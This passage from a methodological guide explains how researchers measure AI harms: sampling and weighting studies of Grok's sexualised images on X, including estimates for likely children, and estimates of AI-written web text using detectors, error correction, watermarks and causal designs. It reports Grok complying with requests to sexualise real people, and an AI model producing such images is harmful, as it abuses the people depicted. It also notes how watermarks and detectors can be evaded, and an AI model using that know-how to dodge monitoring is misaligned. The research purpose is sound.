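6. Record every refusal with its date and form, such as a robots.txt ban, an error or a login page. Then get a small sample from the sites that refused.
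7. Decide who may see the data, when to delete it, and what other researchers will be able to check.
8. Start a second route at the same time, such as a browsing panel alongside an Article 40(4) request, and fix a date for going ahead without the first.

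## Drawing the sample

Even with full access, few researchers could check every item. Grok posted about 4.6 million images on X in eleven days, and one snapshot of the web can contain more than a billion pages of text. Researchers therefore examine a sample and scale up the result, which works only if they know how likely each item was to be selected.

A sampling frame is the list from which researchers draw a sample. An item's inclusion probability is its chance of being in the sample, and its weight is one divided by that probability. If every image has a 1 in 200 chance, each sampled image has a weight of 200, because it represents itself and 199 others. Adding up the weights of the harmful images in the sample gives an estimate of the number of harmful images in the whole frame. An item missing from the frame has an inclusion probability of zero, so no weighting can make up for its absence.

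### Twenty thousand images from Grok

On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a Grok feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Requests surged on 31 December after X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January 2026 (accounts differ) and added restrictions on undressing real people on 14 or 15 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate published its count on 22 January.

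The Center drew 20,000 images at random from the 4.6 million or so that Grok had posted publicly between 29 December and 8 January. This was a simple random sample, so every image in the frame had the same inclusion probability, about 0.43%, and each sampled image had a weight of about 231. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's counts and totals. The intervals below follow from the sample size.

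| Type of image | Number in sample | Estimated total (number × 231.07) | 95% sampling interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexualised, all ages | 12,995 | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualised, likely children | 101 | 23,338 | About 19,000 to 28,000 |

When a type of item is rare, the standard error of its count is close to the square root of the count. For 101 images that is about 10, so the 95% interval extends about 20 either side, from 81 to 121. Multiplying those limits by 231 gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The estimate for children therefore has a margin of about 20%, compared with about 1% for the estimate of all sexualised images from the same sample.

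### Errors that the interval leaves out

The sampling interval covers only random sampling error and assumes that the Center classified every image correctly. The Center used AI-assisted classification and manual review, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). If this process wrongly flagged one image in 1,000, it would add about 20 images to either count. That would hardly affect the count of 12,995 but would account for a fifth of the count of 101.

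The interval is also valid only if the frame is complete. The Center's frame covered only images that were public on X, so it excluded anything people made privately in Grok's app or on its website. Images can also disappear before anyone collects them. The Independent reports that 29% of the images of children were still available on 15 January, so a team that started collecting that day would have missed most of them.

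Finally, the Center measured sexualised images, which aren't necessarily abusive. Its definition included images of people in underwear or swimwear. The Center didn't examine the original photos or the users' requests, so it couldn't tell which images were edits of real photos, whether the originals were already sexualised, or whether the people in them had consented. MLex's headline calls all three million images "deepfakes", which the data don't support.

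### A second count from a larger sample

On the same day, *The New York Times* published *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), which estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images (41%) were sexualised images of women. The reporters used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They examined 525,000 images, about 26 times as many as the Center. If those images were a random sample, the sampling error would be only 0.13 percentage points, so chance can't explain the 24-point gap between 41% and the Center's 65%.

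The frames were similar. Conger and colleagues took their total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and counted from 31 December to 8 January. The Center's period was two days longer. At the average rate for the nine days before 31 December, two more days would add about 70,000 images. That is roughly a third of the difference between the totals, and rounding could explain much of the rest.

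The definitions differed more, because the Center also counted men and children. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, describes 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people were women. Applying that 81% to the Center's result gives about 53% for women, which closes half of the gap. According to The Independent, the Center put the number of images of women at almost two million, or about 43% of the total, which would close nearly all of the gap.

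The choice of days matters too. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one 24-hour period in early January. The Center's total works out at about 11,400 an hour. The two counts used different definitions, but even with the same definition, a single day couldn't represent the whole period because use changed so quickly. AI Forensics found that the share of images with minimal clothing had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January.

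### Sampling without a list

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, had no list of Grok's conversations, so they sampled moments in time. They set up ten accounts that opened Grok's public replies page at random times and collected the latest conversations, usually about 20. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they collected 2,039,067 conversations, and Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them. A model and then a human reviewer looked for cases in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. They confirmed 1,526 cases (3.05%) among the 50,041 conversations whose images they could still retrieve.

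The fall from 65% in January to 3% partly reflects X's restrictions, but the two figures measure different things. For example, a swimwear advert that Grok invented would count towards the first figure but not the second.

Fontana and colleagues call their sample approximately random, but the approximation is weakest when traffic varies. If Grok answers 20 conversations a minute, a conversation stays among the latest 20 for a minute. At 200 a minute, it stays for six seconds and is a tenth as likely to enter the sample. Conversations from busy periods therefore need larger weights, or the estimate will be biased if abusive requests are more or less common at those times.

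Missing images add more uncertainty. The model couldn't retrieve the images for 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users or X had deleted them. The share of abusive conversations would be 2.96% if none of these were abusive and 5.75% if all of them were. Abusive images seem more likely than others to be deleted, so the true share is probably above 2.96%.

Unlike the Center, Fontana and colleagues had the users' requests, which gave them some evidence about consent. In 57 cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding those cases lowers the estimate to 2.94%. But a user can pretend to be the person in a photo, and a user who refers to the person as "her" may have her permission.

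A few users also had a large effect on the result. The 1,526 cases came from 839 people, and the nine most active accounted for 20.3% of the cases. If those nine had stayed off X for the five weeks, the rate would have been about 2.4%. The figure may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate over the next five weeks, even if it describes these five well.

### Sampling the web in two stages

Common Crawl, a non-profit, regularly scans the public web and publishes each scan with an index of its pages. Visokay and colleagues used that index as the sampling frame for their 24% estimate, drawing 5.1 million pages from 71 scans taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words.

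The researchers wanted to compare the best-connected websites with the rest, but a simple random sample would have included too few of the best-connected ones. The top 0.001% of domains by PageRank, about 900 in each snapshot, include WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard. A random draw of 20,000 domains would contain, on average, 0.2 of these 900.

Visokay and colleagues therefore divided the domains into strata, groups sampled separately so that researchers can choose how many items to take from each. The first stratum held the top 0.001% of the ranking. The next four extended down to the top 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and the last held the remaining 90%. The team took every domain in the first stratum and a random selection from each of the others. To set the size of each selection, they averaged the stratum's share of pages and its share of PageRank, then took the square root.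 This gave them enough central sites for a comparison without neglecting the small sites that make up most of the web.

At the second stage, the team drew random pages within each chosen domain. A page's inclusion probability is the chance of drawing its domain multiplied by the chance of drawing the page from that domain. Suppose a stratum has 80 million domains and the team draws 5,000, so a dog-walking business's domain has a 1 in 16,000 chance of being drawn. If its site has 12 pages and the team takes four, each page has a 1 in 3 chance. Each page's inclusion probability is therefore 1 in 48,000, and each of the four pages drawn has a weight of 48,000.

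Each website in this design is a cluster, meaning that its pages enter the sample together. Pages from the same site provide less information than the same number of independent pages, because a business that uses AI for one page probably uses it for others. The equivalent number of independent pages is the sample size divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pages per site and ρ is how strongly pages on the same site resemble each other, from 0 to 1. A typical snapshot has about 72,000 pages from 20,000 domains, so m is 3.6. If ρ were 0.5, those pages would be as informative as about 31,000 independent ones.

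Visokay and colleagues left this resemblance out of their statistical model because including it would have required too much computing. They expect the omission to have little effect on their estimates, but the 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% for August 2026 is probably somewhat too narrow.

### Restoring the proportions of the web

A sample with so many central sites doesn't represent the web, so its plain average would be misleading. Visokay and colleagues corrected for this with poststratification: they estimated a result for each type of page, then weighted each result by how common that type is. Suppose 30% of a sample's 500 .com pages and 6% of its 500 .gov pages contain AI text. The plain average is 18%. If 98% of the pages in the frame are .com and 2% are .gov, the poststratified estimate is 29.5%.

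The study sorts pages into types, or cells, by stratum, language, length and domain ending. The method assumes that the sampled pages in a cell resemble the rest. This could fail if large and small sites differ, because a site with 100,000 generated pages may contribute no more pages to the sample than a site with a dozen. The inclusion probabilities would correct for this, but poststratification by cell does not. If the larger sites in a cell use more AI text, the estimate for that cell will be too low.

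The estimates for August 2026 vary a great deal between groups:

| Group | Pages with AI text |
| --- | --- |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The figure for pages without English is the least certain of the three language estimates. It ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% under other reasonable assumptions, mainly about how well the detector works in languages besides English.

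Some of the differences between domain endings could come from the kinds of pages they contain. When Visokay and colleagues gave every ending the same mix of language, length and centrality, the gap between .com and .gov shrank from 23.6 to 18.9 percentage points. However, the types of page found on .gov sites cover only 22.5% of that mix, so the adjusted .gov figure relies heavily on the model's predictions.

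### From pages to readers

Visokay and colleagues obtained the 24% figure by counting pages. They also define an exposure weighting, which uses PageRank instead of the number of pages, but they report no results for it. Their shares for each stratum allow a rough calculation. The study's text gives August 2026 prevalence for only three of the six strata, so the table uses assumed values for the other three, chosen to rise steadily and to reproduce an overall figure close to 24%.

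| Stratum | Share of domains | Share of pages | Share of PageRank | Pages with AI text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0.001% | 4.2% | 30.2% | 11.6% |
| Upper-middle | 0.009% | 5.1% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Middle | 0.09% | 9.4% | 11.2% | 17% (assumed) |
| Lower-middle | 0.9% | 15.0% | 11.8% | 21% (assumed) |
| Bottom | 9% | 28.3% | 15.4% | 25% (assumed) |
| Tail | 90% | 38.0% | 21.3% | 27.5% |

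Weighting each stratum's prevalence by its share of pages gives an overall prevalence of 23.4%. Weighting by share of PageRank instead gives 18.9%, so someone following links at random would meet AI text on about 19% of pages. Other assumed values that keep the same order and the same overall prevalence change the second figure by less than a percentage point. Both results are approximate because the shares of pages and PageRank are averages over all 71 snapshots.

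PageRank is a rough substitute for readership. It leaves out people who arrive through search engines and apps, and it counts links that few people click. WordPress.org, for example, ranks highly partly because so many sites built with its software link to it, often in a footer. Every page also gets its domain's rank, so a rarely read support thread counts as much as the home page.

A browsing panel could supply better weights. If 60% of the panel's visits went to the top stratum and the rest followed the PageRank shares, the exposure figure would fall to about 16%. That figure would still rest on the assumption that the pages people read are typical of their stratum. Detecting AI text on the pages that panel members open would remove that assumption.

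### What no crawl contains

Like other web archives, Common Crawl omits private messages, apps, pages behind logins and sites that block its crawler. It therefore misses many of the largest social media platforms, even where their posts are public, so the 24% estimate doesn't measure how much AI text people see in a group chat or a social media feed.

The minimum length removed more pages, because about 42% of those in Common Crawl's snapshots had too little readable text. This excluded most stand-alone comments, reviews and short posts. A long comment thread could qualify, but the detector treated it as one document, so it would label a thread with three AI-written comments among forty as either wholly AI or wholly human.

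The minimum length also helps explain the gap between the 32.8% for English pages and the 10% that Bestvater and colleagues found. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would have flagged 13% to 19% if they had included English pages of any length. All of that range is above 10%, so the choice of pages can't fully explain the gap, although they describe the range as bracketing the 10%.

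Some private material does become visible. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. But researchers can't generalise that finding to all private use of Grok without knowing how likely each conversation was to be included.

### How rarity raises the sample size

To estimate a share p to within 20% of its value with 95% confidence, a researcher needs a simple random sample of about 96 × (1 − p)/p items. For a rare harm, the researcher therefore has to check enough items to find about 96 cases.

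| Share of items with the harm | Items needed |
| --- | --- |
| 65%, as for sexualised images in the Center's sample | About 50 |
| 3%, as for the abusive requests in February and March | About 3,100 |
| 0.5%, as for sexualised images of children | About 19,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 960,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 96 million |

The Center's sample of 20,000 images was therefore about the minimum for a useful estimate of the images of children, and far larger than it needed for sexualised images in general. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many images.

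Manual review takes less work if a classifier first sorts the items into likely and unlikely cases and reviewers concentrate on the likely ones. Fontana and colleagues used a classifier that flagged 2,643 of 50,041 conversations, and a reviewer checked every flagged one. The risk is that the classifier misses some cases.

To test the model, three reviewers labelled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations. The model had found about 98% of the cases in this sample, which suggests that it missed about one. Fontana and colleagues conclude that the model probably missed few cases. But each flagged conversation in the test represents 26 others, while each unflagged one represents 474. If the model missed one case among the 100 unflagged conversations, there may be about 474 more in the full set, which would raise the estimate from 3% to 4%. With only 100 unflagged conversations checked, the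 number missed could be anywhere from about a dozen to 2,600.

Checking 5,000 unflagged conversations would narrow that range to roughly 340 to 610 if 1% of them were cases. Fontana and colleagues used a single reviewer for the flagged conversations to limit how many people had to look at disturbing images. Nearly all the unflagged ones would be harmless, so several reviewers could share the work of checking them with much less distress.

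## Recognising AI output and correcting for errors

Reviewers can usually tell whether an image is sexualised by looking at it, but few people can reliably tell whether a model wrote a web page, so studies of AI text depend on detectors. Every detector makes mistakes, sometimes enough to change a study's result. A researcher who knows the detector's error rates can correct the estimated number of AI-written pages without knowing which pages were misclassified.

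### How text detectors work

Some detectors are classifiers that learn from labelled examples. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind two of the main estimates of AI text on the web. They collected reviews, stories, news and educational pages that people had written before modern chatbots, and had three language models write a counterpart to each one. They also had the models edit the human originals, with instructions ranging from "Fix any mistakes" to "Make it more descriptive". They measured how much each edited text differed from its original, then trained a model to predict that difference from the edited version alone. The detector gives each text a score from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to choose a threshold.

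Other detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a text has low perplexity if its words tend to have high probabilities. AI text usually has low perplexity, but so does some human text. Binoculars, a free detector of this type, therefore divides a text's perplexity by a baseline that measures how predictable one language model's guesses are to another. A low ratio suggests that the text is AI output. Binoculars doesn't need labelled examples, but it can misclassify famous texts as AI output. In one study, it misclassified a site that hosts the Bible, which is common in training data.

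The two types of detector differ most on edited text. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that an EditLens detector flagged 65% of passages that a model had polished heavily and 13% of those it had polished lightly, while Binoculars flagged 18% and 6%. A study that uses Binoculars will therefore mostly count text that AI wrote outright. This matters because, according to an OpenAI study that Thai and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT are for changes to the user's own text.

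### What a flag on one page is worth

Sensitivity is the share of AI items that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of human items it leaves unflagged. The false-positive rate is one minus specificity.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 websites are AI-written, and a detector flags all of them but also flags 1% of the human-written ones. It flags 595 sites, of which 95, or about one in six, are human-written. That share rises as AI-written sites become rarer.

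Detectors can look more accurate on standard test collections than they are on the web. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, and neither made a mistake. By the rule of three, each could still have a false-positive rate of up to 1.5%. Web pages can also be harder to classify than test texts. Visokay and colleagues set the free version of Pangram to flag 1% of human text in a test collection. At that setting, it flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022, and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language.

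Detectors wrongly flag some people's writing more often than others'. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, reports that seven early detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native English speakers, but hardly any by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The false-positive rate also depends on which labels are counted as AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT. Both had very low false-positive rates for the label "AI". Counting the label "mixed" as AI use raised Pangram's rate a lot but GPTZero's only a little. When the study also accepted GPTZero's lower-confidence verdicts, GPTZero's rate was about ten times as high.

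Bestvater and colleagues ran 62,370 of their pages through both the free and the commercial Pangram detectors. The two agreed on 96% of pages, but this figure is high partly because neither flagged most pages. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If both flagged the same share of pages, these figures imply that each flagged about 5%, and that only about 63% of the pages flagged by one were also flagged by the other. The totals were close because each detector flagged roughly the same number of pages that the other did not, so a total can be fairly reliable even if many of the individual verdicts are not.

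### Correcting the total

Let p be the true share of AI pages. The detector flags some AI pages correctly and some human pages by mistake, so:

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the flags that would appear if humans had written every page. Dividing by the denominator then scales up the result to account for AI pages the detector missed.

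Bestvater and colleagues flagged 9.35% of .com pages in early 2026 and 1.07% in the second half of 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and the rate was almost the same in 2021, so nearly all the earlier flags should be false positives. Taking 1.07% as the false-positive rate gives a specificity of 98.93%. If we assume a sensitivity of 80%, the true share is (0.0935 + 0.9893 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.9893 − 1) = 0.0828 / 0.7893, or about 10.5%.

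| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected share of .com pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1.07% | 10.5% |
| 60% | 1.07% | 14.1% |
| 95% | 1.07% | 8.8% |
| 80% | 0% | 11.7% |
| 80% | 3% | 8.2% |

With more than 41,000 .com pages, random sampling error is only about 0.4 percentage points either way. The assumptions about the detector matter far more, and a larger sample wouldn't make them more certain.

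The correction has the greatest effect where AI text is rare. On .edu pages, Bestvater and colleagues flagged 0.64% in late 2022 and 1.03% in early 2026, so the corrected share for 2026 is about 0.5%, half the raw figure. But these percentages represent about 11 and 16 pages, so chance could easily explain the difference. The formula can also give a negative share, as it does for .com pages in late 2021, when the detector flagged 1.04%. A small negative result like this is consistent with a true share of zero.

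Liang estimates the share of AI text without classifying any individual document. The method compares how often words appear in human and AI sentences, then finds the mixture of the two that best matches a new collection. Suppose a word appears in 1 in 1,000 human sentences and 20 in 1,000 AI sentences. If 4.8 in 1,000 sentences in a new collection contain it, the AI share is (4.8 − 1) / (20 − 1), or 20%. This is the same correction, with the word as a very weak detector. Using many words makes the estimate more precise. In tests on mixtures of human and AI peer reviews with known proportions, the error was below 2.4%.

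Lists of words that suggest AI writing become outdated. Bestvater and colleagues counted words such as "delve" and "tapestry" in pages published after ChatGPT's release. Their rate fell from 28.2 to 26.0 per 10,000 words between late 2025 and early 2026, while em dashes, another supposed sign of AI, rose from 8.6 to 11.2. Models or the people using them may be avoiding these words.

### Error rates that differ by page

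A single pair of error rates can't be right for every page. On human pages from before 2022, the free Pangram detector was more likely to make mistakes on .com than on .edu, while Binoculars was the reverse:

| Human-written English-only pages | Free Pangram detector flags | Binoculars flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
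| Most central websites | 7.9% | 3.8% |

Applying one false-positive rate to all of these pages would make some differences in detector error look like differences in AI use. Visokay and colleagues therefore built a Bayesian model, which starts with plausible ranges for the unknown quantities and uses data to narrow them. It estimates prevalence and error rates together, so uncertainty about the detectors widens the intervals around the results.

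The model estimates false positives using 30 web snapshots from 2019 to 2021 as controls. They come from the same archive as the later pages, so they contain the same sorts of menus, adverts and odd writing. If a few of those early pages contained AI text, the model would overestimate false positives and underestimate AI text in later years. The team checked for this by running 20,100 control pages through the newer commercial detector Pangram 4. It flagged only two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the free version had flagged.

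The team measured sensitivity on labelled test collections because it needed texts that AI was known to have written. It excluded a detector's results on any collection that overlapped with that detector's training data. Including those results would have raised the free Pangram detector's average sensitivity on fully AI-written English text from 0.725 to 0.899, and made estimates of the amount of AI text about 20% too low.

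Sensitivity is much lower in languages other than English. Binoculars caught only 15.1% of non-English AI text, so the team used it only on pages containing English. The free Pangram detector caught 36.3%, which is unsurprising because the model card for Pangram's *editlens_Llama-3.2-3B* lists English as its only language. Low sensitivity magnifies other errors because it makes the formula's denominator small. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimate by nearly three points at 36.3% sensitivity, and would change it by about seven at 15.1%. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the test collections covered.

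On English pages, the model combines the two detectors. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both flag a page is:

p × sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂)

The assumption that the two detectors make errors independently works well on human pages. Both flagged the same 5,278 of 1.77 million control pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. But they tend to miss the same AI text, so the lack of a flag from either is weaker evidence of human authorship than it would be if their errors were independent.

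Binoculars contributes little to the estimate, so the result for English depends mostly on one detector. Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Pangram flagged, and according to the fitted model, it performs close to chance on web pages.

The model's greatest weakness is that nobody has control pages from 2026. If flags become more common, there may be more AI text, or the detector may be making more mistakes on newer human writing. Visokay and colleagues assume that the error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. In versions that keep this assumption and let AI use vary over time, the estimate for August 2026 ranges from 22.3% to 24.2%. Without any change in error rates, it is 27.7%, though that version fits the data much worse. In a small trial that let the error rates change gradually, the estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how freely they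 could change. The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% is therefore valid only if the single-change assumption is roughly right.

### Why one study finds 10% and another 33%

Bestvater and colleagues flagged 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues, using the same archive and the same free Pangram detector, estimated 32.8% for English-only pages a month later.

Correcting for detector errors explains at most about six percentage points of this gap, and possibly none. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 80%, the 10% would become 11.4%. An estimate of 32.8% corresponds to a flagged share of about 27% if the detector's sensitivity is 72.5%, its average on the test collections. The fitted model implies a sensitivity above 90%, which would put the flagged share at about 33%.

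Page length matters more, because Visokay and colleagues left out the 42% of pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, while Bestvater and colleagues describe no such minimum. A rough calculation shows the effect of this difference and two smaller ones. It assumes that the detector would flag none of the short pages and that short pages are as common in English as in other languages.

| Cumulative change to the Visokay estimate | Result |
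| --- | --- |
| Published figure for English-only pages | 32.8% |
| Add pages with too little text | 19% |
| Add pages that combine English with another language | 16% |
| Go back one month, to July | 15.5% |
| Bestvater and colleagues' figure | 10% |

The second row matches the top of the 13% to 19% range that Visokay and colleagues give without showing their calculation. It isn't clear whether the third row should apply, because Bestvater and colleagues don't say how they treated pages in two languages. If it doesn't, the unexplained gap is about eight points instead of five or six.

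The threshold could account for some of the rest, because a lower one picks up more pages that AI has only lightly edited. Bestvater and colleagues counted any page scoring 0.2 or more, which they chose to match the commercial detector. Visokay and colleagues chose theirs to give a 1% false-positive rate on test text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores from this detector below 0.16 as human, those above 0.63 as AI-generated, and those in between as edited. In one test of Visokay and colleagues' setting, the detector flagged at least a quarter of documents in which AI had written less than a quarter of the text.

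The studies also gave the detector different text. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text of each page, while Bestvater and colleagues used an archive file of all the page's text, which can include menus, cookie notices and footers. The extra text may hide signs of AI writing. Pangram trained the detector on passages of up to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, so a long menu could take up much of one. The check against the commercial detector can't rule out this problem if both detectors received the same text.

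With pages weighted to reflect the web, the setting that Visokay and colleagues used flagged about 3.2% of English-only pages from before 2022. Adding unflagged short pages lowers this to about 1.9%, still nearly twice the 1% that Bestvater and colleagues found. The same adjustment leaves a similar ratio for 2026, at 19% to 10%. The cause of the remaining gap therefore seems to affect human and AI pages alike, which suggests that the studies differ more in threshold or text preparation than in the pages themselves.

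Someone could test this in an afternoon by preparing 10,000 pages both ways, scoring all 20,000 texts and applying both thresholds. The scoring would take 11 minutes at the speed of about 30 texts a second that Visokay and colleagues report.

Bestvater and colleagues' other headline figure, 35%, is for pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages in a snapshot have a date that software can read, and those pages aren't a random sample. The figure is close to the overall share of 32.8% by coincidence. If 35% of new pages and 1% of old ones contained AI text, about 94% of all pages would have to be new for the overall share to reach 32.8%.

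### Judging whole websites

Combining scores from several pages of the same site reduces the effect of an error on any one page. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) uses this approach to find sites whose informative text is mostly AI-generated. It takes 15 pages from each site, removes menus and repeated text, and scores each page with Binoculars. A simple classifier then labels the site based on the spread of its scores.

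To test the method, the team took 10,000 sites archived in 2014 and replaced the main text of 1,172 of them with AI text. With one page per site, the classifier missed about 15% of the AI sites and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human ones. With 15 pages, it missed 1.5% and wrongly flagged 0.12%. In another set of sites, where a model had only polished human-written text, it correctly classified nearly all of them as human.

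Pages from the same site don't provide independent evidence, though. A single Binoculars threshold could identify 87% of the AI pages. If its mistakes were independent, a majority vote of 15 pages would miss only about two AI sites in 10,000. The classifier doesn't use a majority vote, but its much higher miss rate suggests that mistakes tend to cluster by site.

Mostly AI sites made up 2.0% of sites first archived in late 2022 and 25.0% of those first archived in early 2025, but the share fell to 20.9% for January to July 2026. The decline may not be real, because Binoculars is less reliable at recognising text from newer models. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025) reports a pilot in which the method correctly classified all 120 test sites, half of them made with AI website builders. After one of those builders changed its system in September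 2026, the team made 67 new sites with it, and the method detected none of them. It also missed every test site made with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. If the method detected only 60% of mostly AI sites from 2026, their true share would be about 35%.

In a smaller test, Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages, half from the new AI sites and half from 2014. But He and Govindan estimate that using it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. A cheaper option is to run Pangram's detector on a random subset and use the results to estimate Binoculars' current sensitivity.

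The method also covers only sites with 15 suitable English pages, which were 9% of the roughly 1.3 million sites sampled from the archive. The 20.9% therefore describes sites with a fair amount of English prose. It also can't be compared directly with a share of pages, because counting sites and counting pages can give very different results. For example, one group of 18 AI sites that shared an advertising account had more than 290,000 posts between them.

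### Tracing text to one developer's model

Someone monitoring a particular model also needs to know which AI wrote a page. The detectors above only estimate whether any AI was involved.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds as the model writes. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves, and the model slightly favours one of them. Ordinary text uses favoured words about half the time, so a 200-word passage should contain about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. The chance that such a passage contains 130 or more is less than 1 in 50,000. At that rate, a search of 1.6 billion pages could produce up to 32,000 false matches, so the correction formula is still necessary.

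Watermarks work only if the developer uses them and gives somebody the means to check for them. Rewriting the text can remove the watermark, and people who run an open-weight model themselves can often switch watermarking off. But a developer that watermarks its output could search a public web archive for watermarked text and publish the total without revealing its key or any user's conversations.

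Provenance records are signed details attached to a file that show which tool made or edited it. They can identify the developer directly, but they are more useful for images than for web text. If someone copies a chatbot's answer into a web page, any record attached to the original file isn't copied with it. A screenshot of an image also lacks the original's record. A missing record is therefore almost no evidence of who made something.

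Careless publishers sometimes leave other evidence. ChatGPT adds a tag to some links so that websites can see where their visitors came from, and someone who pastes in an answer may publish the tag too. The tag is good evidence that ChatGPT supplied the link, but not that it wrote the surrounding text. He and Govindan found that every guide a car-maintenance site published after ChatGPT's release began with a stray formatting mark of the kind chatbots put around computer code. The mark suggests that the site used AI, but doesn't identify which company's.

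Researchers can use leftover tags to estimate how many web pages were made with ChatGPT only if they know how often people leave the tags in. Suppose a trial shows that 3% of pages made with ChatGPT keep a tag. If 30 in every 100,000 pages on the web have one, about 1% of pages were made with ChatGPT. But if the trial was wrong and only 1% of ChatGPT pages keep a tag, the answer is 3%. The method is better for tracking trends, provided that neither ChatGPT's tagging nor people's editing habits change.

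Writing style is the remaining clue. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* found that AI-edited text used "notably" 27 times as often as human text and "consequently" 21 times as often, but it found no consistent footprint of AI editing in its broader measures of style. Even when AI wrote the text outright, a style that many models share helps to identify it as AI output but not to identify which developer's model produced it.

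A classifier that identifies which model wrote a page needs the same correction as any other detector. Suppose one model wrote 5% of all AI pages, and the classifier correctly identifies 90% of them but also attributes 5% of other models' pages to it. The classifier will attribute 9.25% of AI pages to that model, and just over half of those attributions will be wrong. The correction formula recovers the true 5%, but only if the error rates are up to date, so the researcher would need fresh test texts from every major model whenever a developer releases a new one.

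## Establishing that AI caused the change

To show that AI did any harm, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it, and even an accurate count of AI pages or lost visits doesn't provide that estimate. Some study designs estimate this much better than others.

Evidence of cause can matter in court. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) describes how a US judge refused in September 2025 to give publishers a way to keep their content out of Google's AI products. No publisher had testified, and the judge wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". Competition authorities in the EU, the UK, Brazil and India are now examining how Google's AI search affects publishers.

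Five designs are common, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Design | What the researcher compares | Main assumption | Signs that the assumption is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before-and-after comparison | One site before and after a launch | Nothing else changed | The decline began earlier, or unaffected sites declined too |
| Interrupted time series | A site's actual path and a continuation of its earlier trend | The trend would have continued | The same method finds "effects" on dates when nothing happened |
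| Difference-in-differences | The change at an affected site and the change at a similar, unaffected one | Without the launch, both would have changed in proportion | The two were already diverging before the launch |
| Natural experiment | Groups that an outside event separates, such as a ban, an outage or a staggered launch | The event's time and place had nothing to do with the outcome | The groups differed beforehand, or many people got round the ban |
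| Randomised field experiment | Groups formed by lot in a real setting | People stay in their group and don't affect the other group | More people drop out of one group than the other |

The order is only a rough guide. Researchers usually analyse a ban or a staggered launch with difference-in-differences, which depends on a suitable comparison group, so a natural experiment with a poor comparison group can be weaker evidence than an ordinary study with a good one.

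### A fall after a launch

News reports about lost traffic mostly rely on before-and-after comparisons. For example, UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's traffic from unpaid search results fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. Google made AI Overviews, the summaries it places above many search results, standard in the US in May 2024. About two-thirds of the period came before that, so AI Overviews can't explain any loss in those months.

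Results can also vary from site to site. *AI Overviews cut a French site's daily clicks from 750 to 400* (Rijo, 2026) also describes a second French site that fell from about 80 clicks a day to 25, but two of the five sites in the same dataset held steady. If only the owners of sites with losses had come forward, the case against AI summaries would have looked much stronger.

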